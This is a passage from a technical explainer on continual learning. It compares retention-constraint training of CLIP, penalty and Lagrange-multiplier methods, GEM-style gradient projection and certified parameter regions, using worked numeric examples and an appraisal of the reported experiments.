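The number of steps grows with 1/δ³, so doubling δ would cut the number of steps to an eighth. Li and colleagues try to increase δ by giving each task some parameters of its own.

The last operation in CLIP's text encoder multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix W, the *head*, to produce the list that the program compares with the picture's. Normally every sentence goes through the same head. With task-dependent heads, the sentence for task k goes through

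W_k = W + U_k × V_kᵀ

where U_k and V_k are narrow matrices, in this case 32 columns wide. For the version of CLIP in the experiments, the two narrow matrices hold 32,768 numbers per task, compared with 262,144 for a complete extra head. All the entries of U_k start at zero, so at the beginning every W_k equals W and the new model still gives the same answers as the old one.

The heads help because the gradients for their separate parameters can't cancel. If the snow task and the rain task in the example above each get one extra parameter that affects only that task, at a rate of 1, the gradients become (1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0.1, 0, 1). Their sum is (0, 0.1, 1, 1), and the largest possible δ rises from 0.07 to about 1.

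Lemma 4 in the paper makes this precise for the start of training. It uses the *smallest singular value* of the constraint gradients, which measures how close some combination of them comes to cancelling. Li and colleagues calculated this value for CLIP with 1,000 examples per protected task. During training, it fell from 23.9 to 15.1 with a shared head and from 24.1 to 16.3 with task-dependent heads.

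These differences are small. Taken at face value, an 8% increase in δ would reduce the number of steps by about a fifth. Yet when Li and colleagues removed the heads, the retention ratio and the accuracy on fog fell in almost every comparison, and the models had trouble reaching a retention ratio of 100%. The heads may well help for a simpler reason: they let the model adjust the sentence for "foggy" without changing the one for "snowy".

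The lemma also simplifies the heads by treating the loss on snow as depending only on the snow head. But to label a new picture, the program compares it with every sentence, and each sentence goes through its own head. A change to the foggy head can still make the program label snowy pictures as foggy, so the retention constraints remain necessary.

### Squared penalty against hinge penalty

The squared penalty has a flaw that one variable is enough to show. Minimise −w subject to w ≤ 0. The answer is w = 0. With the squared penalty, the problem becomes

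minimise −w + (β/2) × max(w, 0)²

For positive w the slope is −1 + βw, which is zero at w = 1/β. With a penalty factor of β = 100, the result settles at w = 0.01, just outside the permitted region. A larger β makes the violation smaller, but no finite β removes it, because the penalty's term βw is zero at w = 0 and cannot offset the −1 from the target. Li and colleagues remark that under mild conditions a large enough β gives the two problems the same solution, but that does not happen in this example.

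Their theorem doesn't rely on that remark. It sets β to 1/(εδ), which gives a violation of exactly ε in this example, where δ is 1. The flaw is also harmless when the weights fall to zero by themselves, as they did in the run on fog, but it matters when the target task still conflicts with a protected task at the end of training. In that case, the engineers could require the new loss to be slightly lower than the old one. In the example, requiring w ≤ −0.01 with β still at 100 makes the result settle at 0.

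Raising β also means training has to take smaller steps. Gradient steps larger than 2/β repeatedly overshoot the minimum, so the limit is 0.02 when β is 100 and 0.0025 when β is 800.

The *hinge penalty* uses the violation itself instead of its square:

minimise −w + β × max(w, 0)

When w is negative, the slope is −1, so w rises. When w is positive, the slope is β − 1, so w falls for any β above 1. As a result, w settles at exactly 0. The weight on a violated constraint is always β, however small the violation, so the penalty can counteract the target without a remaining violation.

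With the hinge penalty, any single factor above 5 also solves the earlier snow and rain example, giving x = 0.2 and y = 0. A fixed weight of 5 hurt the target task because it kept pushing the rain loss down, whereas the hinge penalty is zero once the rain loss returns to its old level. The factor only caps the weight, so a factor large enough for the hardest task doesn't harm the easier ones.

Yang and colleagues proved that this works more generally. If a condition like Li and colleagues' fourth assumption holds, a constant factor β slightly above L/δ is enough, where L is the steepest slope the target loss can have. At any point that violates a constraint, the penalty's slope is then at least βδ, which is steeper than the target loss's slope, so training can't converge there. Their algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many steps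 instead of 128.

The training program uses a corrected moving average to estimate how much the model violates each constraint. A plain moving average lags because it includes estimates from earlier versions of the model. To correct for this, the program runs the current and previous versions on the same examples and adds a multiple of the difference in their losses to the average. This tracks how the latest step changed the loss, without the noise of comparing different images.

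Yang and colleagues compared the two penalties on CLIP, with fog as the target and the other five weather conditions protected. They tried penalty factors from 0.01 to 20 for the hinge and from 80 to 800 for the squared penalty. The hinge satisfied all the constraints with a factor of 10, and the squared penalty needed 800. On a task where the constraints limited how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, the factors were 20 for the hinge and 800 for the squared penalty.

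The hinge penalty's factor of 10 and the squared penalty's factor of 800 can't be compared directly, because the squared penalty's weight on a constraint depends on the size of the violation. In Li and colleagues' formula, a squared penalty with a factor of 800 gives a weight of 10 when the violation is 0.0125, and a higher weight when it is larger. (Yang and colleagues write the squared penalty without the ½, so the matching violation may be half as large.) For smaller violations, the squared penalty's weight shrinks toward zero, while the hinge penalty's weight stays at 10. A more useful comparison is between runs that satisfied the constraints about equally well, where accuracy on the target rose faster with the hinge penalty.

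The theoretical threshold is a poor guide to choosing the factor. On the fairness task, Yang and colleagues measured a smallest singular value of about 0.0001 by the end of training. With 14 constraints, their theory would require a factor around 140,000 times the steepest slope of the target loss, but 20 was enough. Engineers therefore have to try several factors and compare the resulting constraint violations.

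### A smoothed hinge

The hinge penalty has a kink at zero, where its weight jumps from 0 to β. With β = 10 and a step size of 0.01, w in the one-variable example rises by 0.01 per step until it crosses zero, and then the next step moves it back by 0.09. This cycle repeats unless the steps shrink. Noise in the estimates adds to the jumping, since a task close to its limit can switch between full weight and none.

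*Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* replaces the jump with a short ramp. The weight is the violation divided by a small number λ, up to a maximum of ρ. If λ is 0.001 and ρ is 10, a violation of 0.002 gets a weight of 2, and any violation of 0.01 or more gets a weight of 10. With these values, the penalty is a squared penalty with a factor of 1,000 for violations below 0.01 and an ordinary hinge above that. The ramp makes training smoother but brings back a little of the leftover violation. In the one-variable example, w settles at 0.001.

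| Penalty | Weight on a violated constraint | Result in the one-variable example | Steps needed when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, factor 100 | 100 × violation | 0.01 | 128 times as many |
| Hinge, factor 10 | 10 | 0 | 64 times as many |
| Smoothed hinge, λ = 0.001, maximum 10 | 1,000 × violation, up to 10 | 0.001 | 32 times as many |

The last column compares proven upper limits that rest on somewhat different assumptions, so it doesn't rank the methods by their speed on a real model. The smoothed version is attractive in practice because its convergence theory covers momentum, in which each step also uses the gradients of earlier ones, while Yang and colleagues' theory covers only plain gradient steps. The researchers could also combine the smoothed version with Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. In experiments on CLIP with fog and overcast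 skies as targets, the smoothed hinge reached higher target accuracy than the squared penalty, with similar violations.

Those experiments left out the plain hinge, on the grounds that plain gradient steps fail to train the kind of network that CLIP uses. That is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' success with the plain hinge on CLIP, especially as the two papers share four authors. The earlier experiment may have used an adaptive optimiser instead of the plain gradient steps in the theory. How much the smoothing itself contributes will remain unclear until someone compares the plain and smoothed versions using the same optimiser.

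### Lagrange-multiplier methods

A penalty computes each weight afresh from the current violation. A *Lagrange multiplier* is a weight that the program stores and adjusts from step to step. The *Lagrangian* combines the target loss and the constraints:

F(w) + Σ λ_k × h_k(w), with every λ_k ≥ 0

Training alternates between adjusting the parameters w to lower this sum and updating each λ_k, which rises if the model violates constraint k and falls if the model satisfies it with room to spare. The simplest rule adds a small multiple of h_k to λ_k and replaces any negative result with zero. Because λ_k accumulates past violations, it can keep a weight of 5 on snow after the violation has disappeared, which a squared penalty can't do.

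At the solution, the multiplier λ_k is also the rate at which the target loss would fall if the engineers relaxed constraint k. In the example with snow and rain, the multipliers are 5 and 0.5. A tolerance of 0.001 on the snow loss would lower the target loss by about 0.005, and the same tolerance on rain would lower it by only 0.0005. Engineers who have to relax a constraint can use the multipliers to see which one would lower the target loss most.

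Simple alternation can oscillate. In the one-variable example the Lagrangian is −w + λw, and the right multiplier is λ = 1. If w is positive, λ grows beyond 1 and drives w below zero. Then λ shrinks below 1, and w rises again. The *augmented Lagrangian* method damps this oscillation by adding a squared penalty. With λ = 0 and a penalty factor of 100, the first round ends at w = 0.01, as before. The program then adds 100 × 0.01 to λ, which becomes 1, and the next round ends at exactly w = 0. The penalty factor doesn't have to grow, because the multiplier now counteracts the target.

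Li and colleagues considered this method but chose the squared penalty because it is easier to implement and, in the analysis they built on, needs a number of steps of the same order.

Most of the theory for multipliers assumes simpler problems than training a neural network. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens without those assumptions. An earlier method, by Cotter and colleagues, treats training as a game in which one player sets the parameters and the other sets the multipliers. With m constraints, its solution can be a mixture of up to m + 1 models, so protecting 364 tasks could mean storing 365 models. Other work shows that the multiplier approach comes close to solving the original problem, but only if the network is expressive enough, which a small one may not be.

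Bosák and colleagues propose updating each multiplier λ_k by multiplication instead of addition. If the violation is a tenth of a scale p_k, the multiplier grows by 10%, and if the model satisfies the constraint by that margin, it shrinks by 10%. A smaller p_k makes the multiplier change faster. The method averages the change over several steps, much as Li and colleagues average their violation estimates, and keeps the multiplier below a fixed ceiling.

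Estimating h_k from small batches biases this method too, but Bosák and colleagues prove that, with p_k held fixed, the bias makes the constraints stricter than intended. The difference is at most the variance of a single example's contribution divided by 2Bp_k, where B is the batch size. A model that satisfies the stricter constraints also satisfies the original ones. But the stricter constraints could rule out some good models, so the method doesn't let p_k become too small.

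In their experiments on fairness and on networks that must obey physical laws, the method matched or outperformed the best earlier multiplier method. However, they don't prove that it produces a model that satisfies the constraints. They also built a two-parameter problem on which their method and several leading alternatives fail to satisfy the constraints and can remain arbitrarily far from satisfying them. Li and colleagues' theorem rules out such failures only by assuming that violated constraints always pull the model back toward satisfying them.

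### Constraints or a tuned weight

Despite these weak guarantees, Bosák and colleagues argue for constraints over an ordinary weighted sum in high-risk uses such as health care and credit scoring, where a model has to meet requirements as well as being accurate. A requirement such as "no worse at snow" can be written directly as an inequality, whereas the right weight for it depends on everything else in the problem.

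The example with snow and rain shows how easily the right weight changes. If the engineers multiply the target loss by 2, the best permitted model stays the same, but the weights that produce it double to 10 and 1. A fixed weight of 5, which used to protect snow, now lets the snow loss rise by 0.03. A hinge factor of 6 would also be too small, although 20 would work both before and after the change. A multiplier method would adjust the weights automatically.

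The problem is worse in CLIP because the target loss is contrastive, while the protected losses are cross-entropies. These are different kinds of quantities, so a weight of 1 has no natural meaning.

Constrained training still requires tuning. Li and colleagues tried three values of β and three of γ for driving, and much larger values of β, up to 4,000, for scene recognition. But each setting applies to all the protected tasks, whereas a weighted sum that accounted for differences between the tasks would need a separate weight for each one. With only one protected task, this advantage disappears, and trying a few fixed weights may be enough.

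The extra computation depends on how many examples the constraints need. On fairness problems with between 90 and 9,900 constraints, Bosák and colleagues found that constrained methods took at most 1.3 times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training with a regularisation term, and that the number of constraints hardly affected the time. Retention constraints can require more computation because each one needs its own examples. In the scene-recognition experiment, every step used 480 protected examples and a batch of 64 for the target. The old model's losses on the stored pictures don't change during training, so the program can compute them once and save them, but the new model has to process the sampled pictures at every step.

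## What the driving and scene-recognition experiments found

Li and colleagues tested whether constrained training works on a real network by training CLIP to recognise fog, overcast skies, tunnels and dressing rooms. Each time, they checked whether the new model had become worse at any protected task.

### The driving experiments

The experiments used a version of CLIP called ViT-B/16, whose image encoder cuts each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The pictures came from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes labelled with six weather conditions and six types of place (highway, residential area, city street, parking lot, gas station and tunnel). The old model was OpenAI's CLIP fine-tuned on the training pictures, leaving out the foggy ones and the tunnels. It therefore recognised only 17 of the 43 foggy test pictures and 5 of the 47 tunnels. It had trained on thousands of overcast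 pictures and recognised 73.6% of those in the test set.

Each experiment had one target. When the target was fog, the other five weather conditions were protected tasks. When it was overcast skies, there were four protected tasks, with fog left out. When it was tunnels, there were also four, with gas stations left out.

BDD100K has only 57 foggy pictures and 62 tunnels for training, so Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, for captions that named the target. This gave them 11,415 pictures for fog, 4,134 for overcast skies and 23,484 for tunnels. Many captions with the word "tunnel" had nothing to do with tunnels, so they used GPT-4o to filter them. They also added ten times as many random web pictures, which the contrastive loss needs for comparison.

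The experiments mainly varied the number of labelled examples used for each retention constraint, from 100 to 4,000 per protected task. In the tunnel experiment, the larger amounts can't apply to the parking-lot task, because the training set contains only 297 parking-lot examples. The paper doesn't discuss this exception.

### More retention, less improvement

All the figures below except the retention ratios are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

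| Target | Measure | Old model | 100 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | Target accuracy | 10.6% | 93.6% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 87.2% |
| | DevSafety score (points) | 0 | −0.50 | −0.01 | +1.05 | +1.86 |
| | Retention ratio | 100% | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | Target accuracy | 39.5% | 57.2% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 42.8% |
| | DevSafety score (points) | 0 | −2.41 | −0.09 | +0.44 | +0.61 |
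| | Retention ratio | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast | Target accuracy | 73.6% | 87.9% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| | DevSafety score (points) | 0 | −6.55 | −0.43 | +0.12 | +0.46 |
| | Retention ratio | 100% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 100% |

With 4,000 examples per task, all 15 runs passed. But the gain on fog fell from 17.7 points with 100 examples to 3.3 points with 4,000, and the gain on overcast skies fell from 14.3 points to 1.6. Storing more examples constrains the network more, which leaves it less room to improve on the target. The gain on tunnels fell by a much smaller share, from 83.0 points to 76.6, probably mainly because a tunnel looks quite unlike a highway or a parking lot, whereas fog and overcast skies have no sharp boundary between them.

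A developer willing to accept a small loss on protected conditions could have kept more of the gain on fog. With 1,000 examples per task, two of the five fog runs failed the strict test, but the average DevSafety score was −0.09 points with a standard deviation of 0.44. None of five values can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean, so no run lost as much as 1 point on any protected condition. If the test had allowed a measured loss of up to 1 point, all five runs would have passed, and average accuracy on fog would have been 49.3% instead of 42.8%.

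### The six comparison methods

Li and colleagues started six other methods from the same old model:

- FLYP fine-tunes CLIP on all the data together, with the contrastive loss.
- WCCL splits the contrastive loss in two and puts one weight on the protected tasks and another on the target.
- GEM is the gradient-projection method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato.
- Co²L adapts contrastive training to continual learning.
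- DER replays old examples and penalises the model for drifting from its earlier answers.
- The fixed-weight method adds the protected losses to the target loss, all with the same weight.

With 4,000 examples per protected task, they compared as follows. "Worst change" is the average DevSafety score in points.

| Method | Tunnel accuracy | Worst change | Fog accuracy | Worst change | Overcast accuracy | Worst change |
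|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10.6% | 0 | 39.5% | 0 | 73.6% | 0 |
| FLYP | 96.6% | −7.7 | 49.8% | −2.0 | 82.5% | −3.1 |
| WCCL | 63.8% | −8.9 | 20.0% | −1.3 | 91.7% | −4.1 |
| GEM | 39.2% | −8.7 | 25.6% | −4.2 | 91.7% | −6.3 |
| Co²L | 87.2% | −4.8 | 63.6% | −7.2 | 85.1% | −1.4 |
| DER | 32.3% | −1.1 | 23.7% | +0.2 | 86.5% | −1.7 |
| Fixed weight | 86.8% | −9.0 | 22.8% | −1.2 | 96.5% | −26.3 |
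| Retention constraints | 87.2% | +1.9 | 42.8% | +0.6 | 75.3% | +0.5 |

Six methods, three targets and four amounts of data make 72 combinations, and no run passed in 66 of them. The other six all had fog as the target. Three of these used DER, which had a retention ratio of 40% at 1,000 and 2,000 examples and 60% at 4,000, but its accuracy on fog was between 22% and 24%, far below the old model's. FLYP was the only method that had a passing run while improving average accuracy on fog. With 1,000 examples, one of its five runs passed, and accuracy on fog averaged 52.1%.

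The comparison understates the target accuracy the other methods could reach, because Li and colleagues chose every method's settings by retention first. For fog, they therefore reported the fixed-weight method at its largest weight, where one run in five passed the retention test and target accuracy fell to 22.8%. The smallest weight reached 45.1%, but no weight consistently protected clear-weather accuracy. GEM's published fog scores for 2,000 and 4,000 examples are identical to the last digit, so one of them may be a mistake.

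#### One weight for every task

An appendix to the paper compares the changes in each weather condition, in points, when fog is the target and each constraint has 4,000 examples.

| Condition | Retention constraints | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 1 | Fixed weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | +1.2 | −1.9 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Overcast | +8.3 | +6.7 | +9.1 | +11.3 |
| Snowy | +1.2 | +3.3 | +6.7 | +6.6 |
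| Rainy | +2.3 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Partly cloudy | +10.5 | +12.5 | +11.7 | +8.3 |
| Foggy (target) | +3.3 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −16.7 |

Clear weather is the only protected condition where performance drops under a fixed weight. The old model had trained on far more clear pictures than any other kind, so it was probably biased towards answering "clear". Giving every condition the same weight removes that advantage, which improves results on overcast and partly cloudy pictures but worsens them on clear ones.

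The constrained model improved more on overcast and partly cloudy skies than on fog, even though its constraints only required it not to get worse on those skies. Noise in the violation estimates may partly explain this, since it sometimes puts weight on a protected task that needs no correction. Accuracy over the whole test set rose by about 3.0 points, compared with 1.2 with a fixed weight of 0.1.

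### Scene recognition with 364 protected tasks

The scene-recognition experiment used Places365, a data set of about 1.8 million photographs. The target was dressing rooms, the category with the fewest pictures, and each of the 364 protected tasks had 2,000 examples. This time the old model was OpenAI's CLIP without fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues compared their method only with the fixed-weight method, using weights of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With those weights, the model got worse at recognizing 50, 35, 33, 32 and 35 of the protected scenes respectively, and very large weights also made it worse at recognizing dressing rooms. They report that retention constraints preserved the protected scenes and improved recognition of dressing rooms. They show this in plots but don't give a retention ratio or a number for the gain.

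With so many tasks, a model can hardly pass by luck, so passing means it improved on nearly all of them. Improvement was easier here than in a routine update because the old model had never trained on Places365 and the constraints supplied up to 2,000 labelled pictures of every scene. The result shows that the method can handle hundreds of constraints at once, but it is weaker evidence that the method can protect 364 skills a model has already learned well.

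### Which parts of the method mattered

Accuracy on fog improved only when training included the web pictures. With 1,000 examples per protected task, training without them lowered it from the old model's 39.5% to 36.7%. Accuracy was 40.5% with 2,000 web pictures, 41.9% with 5,000 and 49.3% with all of them. The retention ratios, in the same order, were 100%, 80%, 100% and 60%. Li and colleagues saw no clear link between these ratios and the number of web pictures, but one would have been hard to detect with five runs per setting.

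The earlier results on task-dependent heads and the constant penalty factor also come from runs that targeted fog. With the constant factor, every run passed at 2,000 and 4,000 examples per task, which the rising factor didn't achieve. All the fog accuracy comparisons use the same 43 test pictures, so small differences mean little.

### A second update

Developers usually update a model more than once, so Li and colleagues also tried two updates in a row. They first targeted overcast skies and protected the other five weather conditions, including fog. They then picked one of the improved models and fine-tuned it on fog.

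The first update clearly improved accuracy on overcast skies and made no other condition worse. The second improved accuracy on fog and kept or raised it on most other conditions, but accuracy on snow fell slightly. Li and colleagues present this as a success for the framework. The second update failed by their own definition, although the fall may be within the noise of a test on 769 snowy pictures. A single sequence from a hand-picked model also can't show how often two updates in a row would pass.

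### How strong the evidence is

The tunnel experiment gives the strongest evidence that a model can gain a capability without losing others. With 4,000 examples per task, the new model recognised 41 of the 47 tunnels on average, compared with 5 before, and results varied by only about one picture between runs. However, the old model's poor tunnel recognition was partly by design, and most of the other methods also improved it. The constrained runs differed because they did so without a measured loss elsewhere. The evidence for this is weaker for parking lots, since the test set has only 49 of them.

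The gain on fog is too small to establish with 43 pictures. An improvement of 3.3 points means getting an average of 1.4 more foggy pictures right. Even two new correct answers and no new errors would be weak evidence, because if two answers change, a model with no real improvement has a one in four chance of getting that result. Repeating the training five times doesn't help much, because every run is tested on the same 43 pictures.

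Overcast skies have 1,239 test pictures, but the results vary too much between runs to show a clear improvement. The average gain was 1.6 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7. If all five runs had matched or beaten the old model, the standard deviation could have been at most about 3.3. At least one run therefore passed the strict test while getting worse at recognizing overcast skies, the task it was meant to improve.

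The old model's accuracy on overcast pictures also differs between experiments, at 70.1% in the fog experiment and 73.6% in the overcast one. The difference is unexplained, but perhaps the overcast experiment left out the label "foggy", so the model couldn't choose it by mistake. If so, the experiment couldn't have detected protected pictures that the new model would label "foggy" once deployed.

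#### Which pictures decided the settings

The published scores come from the test set, as they should. In the fog experiment, for example, the old model's 70.14% on overcast skies matches 869 correct answers on the 1,239 test pictures, and no whole number of correct answers on the 1,727 validation pictures rounds to 70.14%. Li and colleagues don't say whether they also used the test set to choose the settings.

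Li and colleagues tried 18 combinations of learning rate, penalty factor and averaging rate for their own method, so it matters whether they chose among them on the validation set or the test set. Suppose each combination had a 50% chance of passing in each run. A given combination would pass all five runs about 3% of the time, but at least one of the 18 would do so about 44% of the time if their results were independent. The retention ratios are free of this bias if the choice was made on the validation set, but probably too high if it was made on the test set.

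Luck is unlikely to explain all the results, since retention improved with more examples for all three targets, and the training and validation plots follow similar paths. But the plots show the DevSafety score fluctuating around zero during training while accuracy on the target keeps rising. A model from a slightly earlier or later step could therefore fail by scoring below zero, so developers have to test the exact version they will deploy.

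#### Replications and reviews

No independent group appears to have published a replication. Yang and colleagues and *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* tested different penalties on the driving problem, but both papers share authors with the original. They support the idea that constrained training works on CLIP when the method's developers run it.

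The original paper also seems to have no published reviews, and the public record of the workshop version by Li and colleagues includes none. They have released their code, so another group could repeat the experiments, preferably with several hundred foggy test pictures and settings chosen only on the validation set.

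## Other ways to protect old capabilities

Training under retention constraints penalises a model when a protected loss rises. It passed all the driving runs only when Li and colleagues used up to 4,000 labelled examples per protected task, and it gave no guarantee for a finished model. Engineers can also restrict the direction of each training step, confine the parameters to a region they have checked, leave the old parameters untouched, or pull the new model back towards the old one. One of these methods keeps the old outputs exactly as they were, while another only keeps accuracy above a fixed minimum.

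### Gradient projection

In the earlier example of gradient interference, the fog loss had the gradient (1, 0) and the snow loss had (−0.5, 1), so a step that helped fog harmed snow. Gradient projection replaces the fog gradient with the nearest one that doesn't raise the snow loss. If g is the target gradient and p the protected one, the new gradient is

g − [(g · p)/(p · p)] × p

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. Here g · p is −0.5 and p · p is 1.25, so the program adds 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) to (1, 0) and gets (0.8, 0.4). The product of this gradient with the snow gradient is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so a small step leaves the snow loss unchanged. The fog loss falls by 0.8*s* instead of *s*. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the projection would be zero and training on fog would stop.

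GEM, the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, protects all the old tasks at once. At each step it uses stored examples to compute a gradient for every protected task, then solves a small optimisation problem to change the new task's update as little as possible while harming none of the protected tasks.

A projected step leaves the snow loss unchanged only *to first order*, meaning as long as a straight line approximates the loss well. Suppose the snow loss is half the squared distance from some best point, so that models with equal snow loss lie on a circle around that point. A projected step follows the tangent, which leaves the circle. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of length 0.1 raises the snow loss by 0.1²/2, or 0.005. The next step starts on a slightly larger circle and adds another 0.005, so ten steps add 0.05. A hundred steps of length 0.01 cover the same distance and add only 0.005,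 so smaller steps reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

GEM doesn't correct this drift. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato only check that each step doesn't raise the protected losses, so that they don't have to store the network from the end of the previous task. If a loss rises anyway, the next check starts from the higher loss. A retention constraint always compares the current model with the old one, so accumulated drift shows up as a violation.

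The results on rotated digits fit this explanation. GEM's backward transfer was +5 points after one pass through each task's data, +2 after two passes and −2 after five. Drift may not be the only cause, since more passes also give the network more chances to memorise the stored digits. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also found that backward transfer improved when they pushed each step slightly further in the direction that lowers losses on old tasks. This margin could offset some of the drift.

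#### One constraint for the average

GEM is slow because it needs a separate gradient for every protected task. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced these with one gradient, computed from a random batch drawn from all the stored examples. A-GEM was about 100 times faster than GEM, needed about a tenth of the memory and reached similar average accuracy.

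But A-GEM protects only the average of the old losses. Suppose the rain loss has the gradient (0.7, 1) and the snow loss still has (−0.5, 1). Their average is (0.1, 1), whose dot product with the fog gradient is +0.1, so A-GEM allows the original step. That step lowers the rain loss by 0.7*s* but raises the snow loss by 0.5*s*. GEM would have changed the step to keep the snow loss from rising.

Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that GEM protects better against the worst loss on any single task, while A-GEM favours average accuracy. In their experiments, as the number of tasks grew, GEM had to correct almost every step, while A-GEM corrected far fewer. A-GEM is therefore faster partly because it does not correct conflicts that cancel out in the average, which makes it a poor choice for a developer who has to protect each task.

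Neither method guarantees anything about new pictures. GEM's average DevSafety score in the driving experiments was negative for all three targets, even with 4,000 stored examples per protected task.

### Certified regions

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work out in advance how far the parameters may move. They choose a score φ for which lower is better, such as the error rate on snow, and a limit δ. An update procedure is *δ-safe* if the updated model's expected score on the old task is at most δ, whatever new data the procedure receives. To build such a procedure, they look for a *locally invariant domain*, a connected region T of parameter settings that contains the old model and satisfies

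expected φ(w) ≤ δ for every w in T

Any update that ends inside T is safe, even if someone chose the new training data to do damage. Nobody has to retest the old task as long as conditions stay the same. As with Definition 1, an unchanged model passes if it already meets the limit.

This guarantee covers every possible update, but it sets an absolute floor and doesn't require the new model to match the old one. If the old model recognises 78% of snowy pictures and the floor is 70%, an update that lowers accuracy to 71% is δ-safe, but falls 7 points short of what model developmental safety requires.

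Raising the floor to 78% isn't practical because it would leave the parameters very little room, and the developer also has to allow for sampling error. With 769 held-out snowy pictures and 95% confidence, the earlier formula gives a 4.4-point margin for a single model's accuracy. Even if no parameter setting in the region could turn a right answer on those pictures into a wrong one, the guaranteed floor would be 4.4 points below the old model's measured accuracy.

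#### How to check infinitely many models

A region of parameter space contains infinitely many models, so nobody can test them one by one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use boxes, which set a minimum and maximum value for each parameter, and calculate how much the outputs can vary within a box.

Suppose the last layer of a network receives the numbers 1 and 2 for a snowy picture. Its parameters for "snowy" are 1 and 0.5, which gives a score of 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Its parameters for "clear" are 0.6 and 0.2, which gives a score of 1. If each parameter may move by 0.1 in either direction, each score can change by at most 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. The score for "snowy" is at least 1.7 and the score for "clear" at most 1.3, so every model in the box labels the picture correctly. If the parameters may move by 0.2, the score for "snowy" can fall to 1.4 and the score for "clear" can rise to 1.6, so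 the picture no longer counts as safe.

For a deeper network, the program passes these intervals from layer to layer, which takes no more than four times the computation of an ordinary run. A picture counts as correct only if the lowest possible score for its label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pictures that meet this condition, minus the margin for sampling error.

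The intervals can be much too wide because the calculation treats related numbers as if they varied independently. Suppose a number inside the network can lie anywhere between 1 and 2, the score for "clear" equals that number, and the score for "snowy" is always 0.5 higher. The interval for "snowy" (1.5 to 2.5) still overlaps the interval for "clear" (1 to 2), so the program can't confirm the label. The overestimates grow with each layer. Changes to early layers pass through all the later ones, so in a deep network the box may leave the early layers almost no room to change.

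#### Finding a useful region

A box that contains only the old model is valid but allows no changes to the model, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large one. Their program widens the intervals by gradient steps, and a Lagrange multiplier counteracts the widening when the bound on the error exceeds δ. The search uses the probability of the correct label, which is smooth, and the final check uses accuracy.

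The boxes kept growing as the search went on, but the ones that gave the best results on the next task appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues think the search widens the intervals of parameters that hardly affect the output and leaves almost no room to change those needed for the next task. They therefore stop the search early and save several boxes along the way.

They got a much larger improvement by using a few examples of the next task to shape the box. In one experiment, a network learned two digits, then two more, and had to choose among all the labels. With an ordinary box, it reached 20% accuracy on the second pair. When the box left room only for the 17.5% of parameters that mattered most to the second pair, accuracy rose to 73%. Without examples of the second pair, the best setting reached 39%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points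 for the two shaped boxes.

Once the box is ready, engineers can use any training method. After each step, the program resets any parameter outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. For example, if the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and a training step moves the parameter to 0.75, the program resets it to 0.6. To protect both snow and rain, the engineers can compute a box for each and keep the parameters inside the overlap.

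#### What the experiments found

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs that a small network learns in turn. When the network had to choose among all the digits it had learned, the method's average accuracy was comparable to that of the usual continual learning methods, and it also had a guaranteed minimum. When the network had to tell odd digits from even ones, the method preserved performance on the first pair better than the others did. Using 15,000 stored examples to recompute the box improved accuracy on both problems, and the method then outperformed A-GEM when the network had to choose among all the digits.

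Split-CIFAR10 divides ten kinds of animals and vehicles into pairs in the same way. When the network had to tell animals from vehicles, the method was more accurate than its competitors, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy they reached without any guarantee. That minimum applies to the worst model in the box, while the competitors' accuracies come from particular training runs, so the difference doesn't make the competitors safer. When the network had to choose among all the labels, every method did badly, but the boxes preserved accuracy on the first pair much better than the competitors did.

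In the text experiments, existing language models turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a single layer learned to recognise toxic comments from those numbers. The researchers guaranteed a minimum accuracy for this layer on the original comments, averaged over the two labels, then trained it on five other collections of hateful and harmless text. The guaranteed minimums were high enough to be useful, and accuracy on the new text was sometimes a little below the unprotected baseline and sometimes equal to it or higher. Updating an English sentiment classifier with text in other languages gave similar results. But each set of comparisons used a baseline built on only one language model, so where the protected classifier did better with a different language model, that difference may explain the higher accuracy.

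These experiments don't show that the method works for a large network. The researchers protected a whole network only in the digit experiment. In the photograph and text experiments, they froze everything except the final classifier. Applying the method to CLIP would probably require the same, and the model could then learn to recognize fog only if the frozen image encoder already distinguished it from cloud.

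Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say to use held-out examples when adding the sampling margin, but their published pseudocode uses the same sample to train the first model and compute its box. A developer should calculate the final guarantee on pictures that were not used for either step.

#### InterContiNet

InterContiNet, an earlier method introduced in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), also confines parameters to boxes. It trains the centre of the box first, then shrinks the box until its guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen share of the model's training accuracy. Every later box must lie inside the earlier ones, so the guarantees for old tasks still hold. In one experiment on pictures of clothes, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. With the share set at 95%, accuracy on that task could never fall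 below about 90.5%.

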